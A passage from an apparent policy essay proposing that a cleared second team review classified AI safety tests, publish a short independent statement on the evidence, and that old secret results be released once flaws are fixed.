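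Classified judgments are harder to check because the public can't see even a fair summary of some of the evidence. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees can demand answers from the NSA about secret work, but they may not have staff who can tell a good test harness from a bad one. A second team with security clearances would have that technical skill but not the authority to demand answers. It could come from an allied government's institute or from the kind of research center that the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

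Neither can show voters the evidence. But a second team could review the test or repeat part of it, then publish a short statement of whether the evidence supports the conclusion, how confident the team is, and whether it disagrees with the agency on anything important. Voters would still have to take someone's word, but not only that of the agency that ran the test. The statement would be worth much less if that agency could edit it or choose the team.

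Much of the secrecy could also be temporary. Once a company has fixed a flaw, or a test has lost its value because every leading model passes it, an institute could release the old results and any questions that are safe to publish. Outsiders could then check whether the institute's earlier warnings and reassurances were right.
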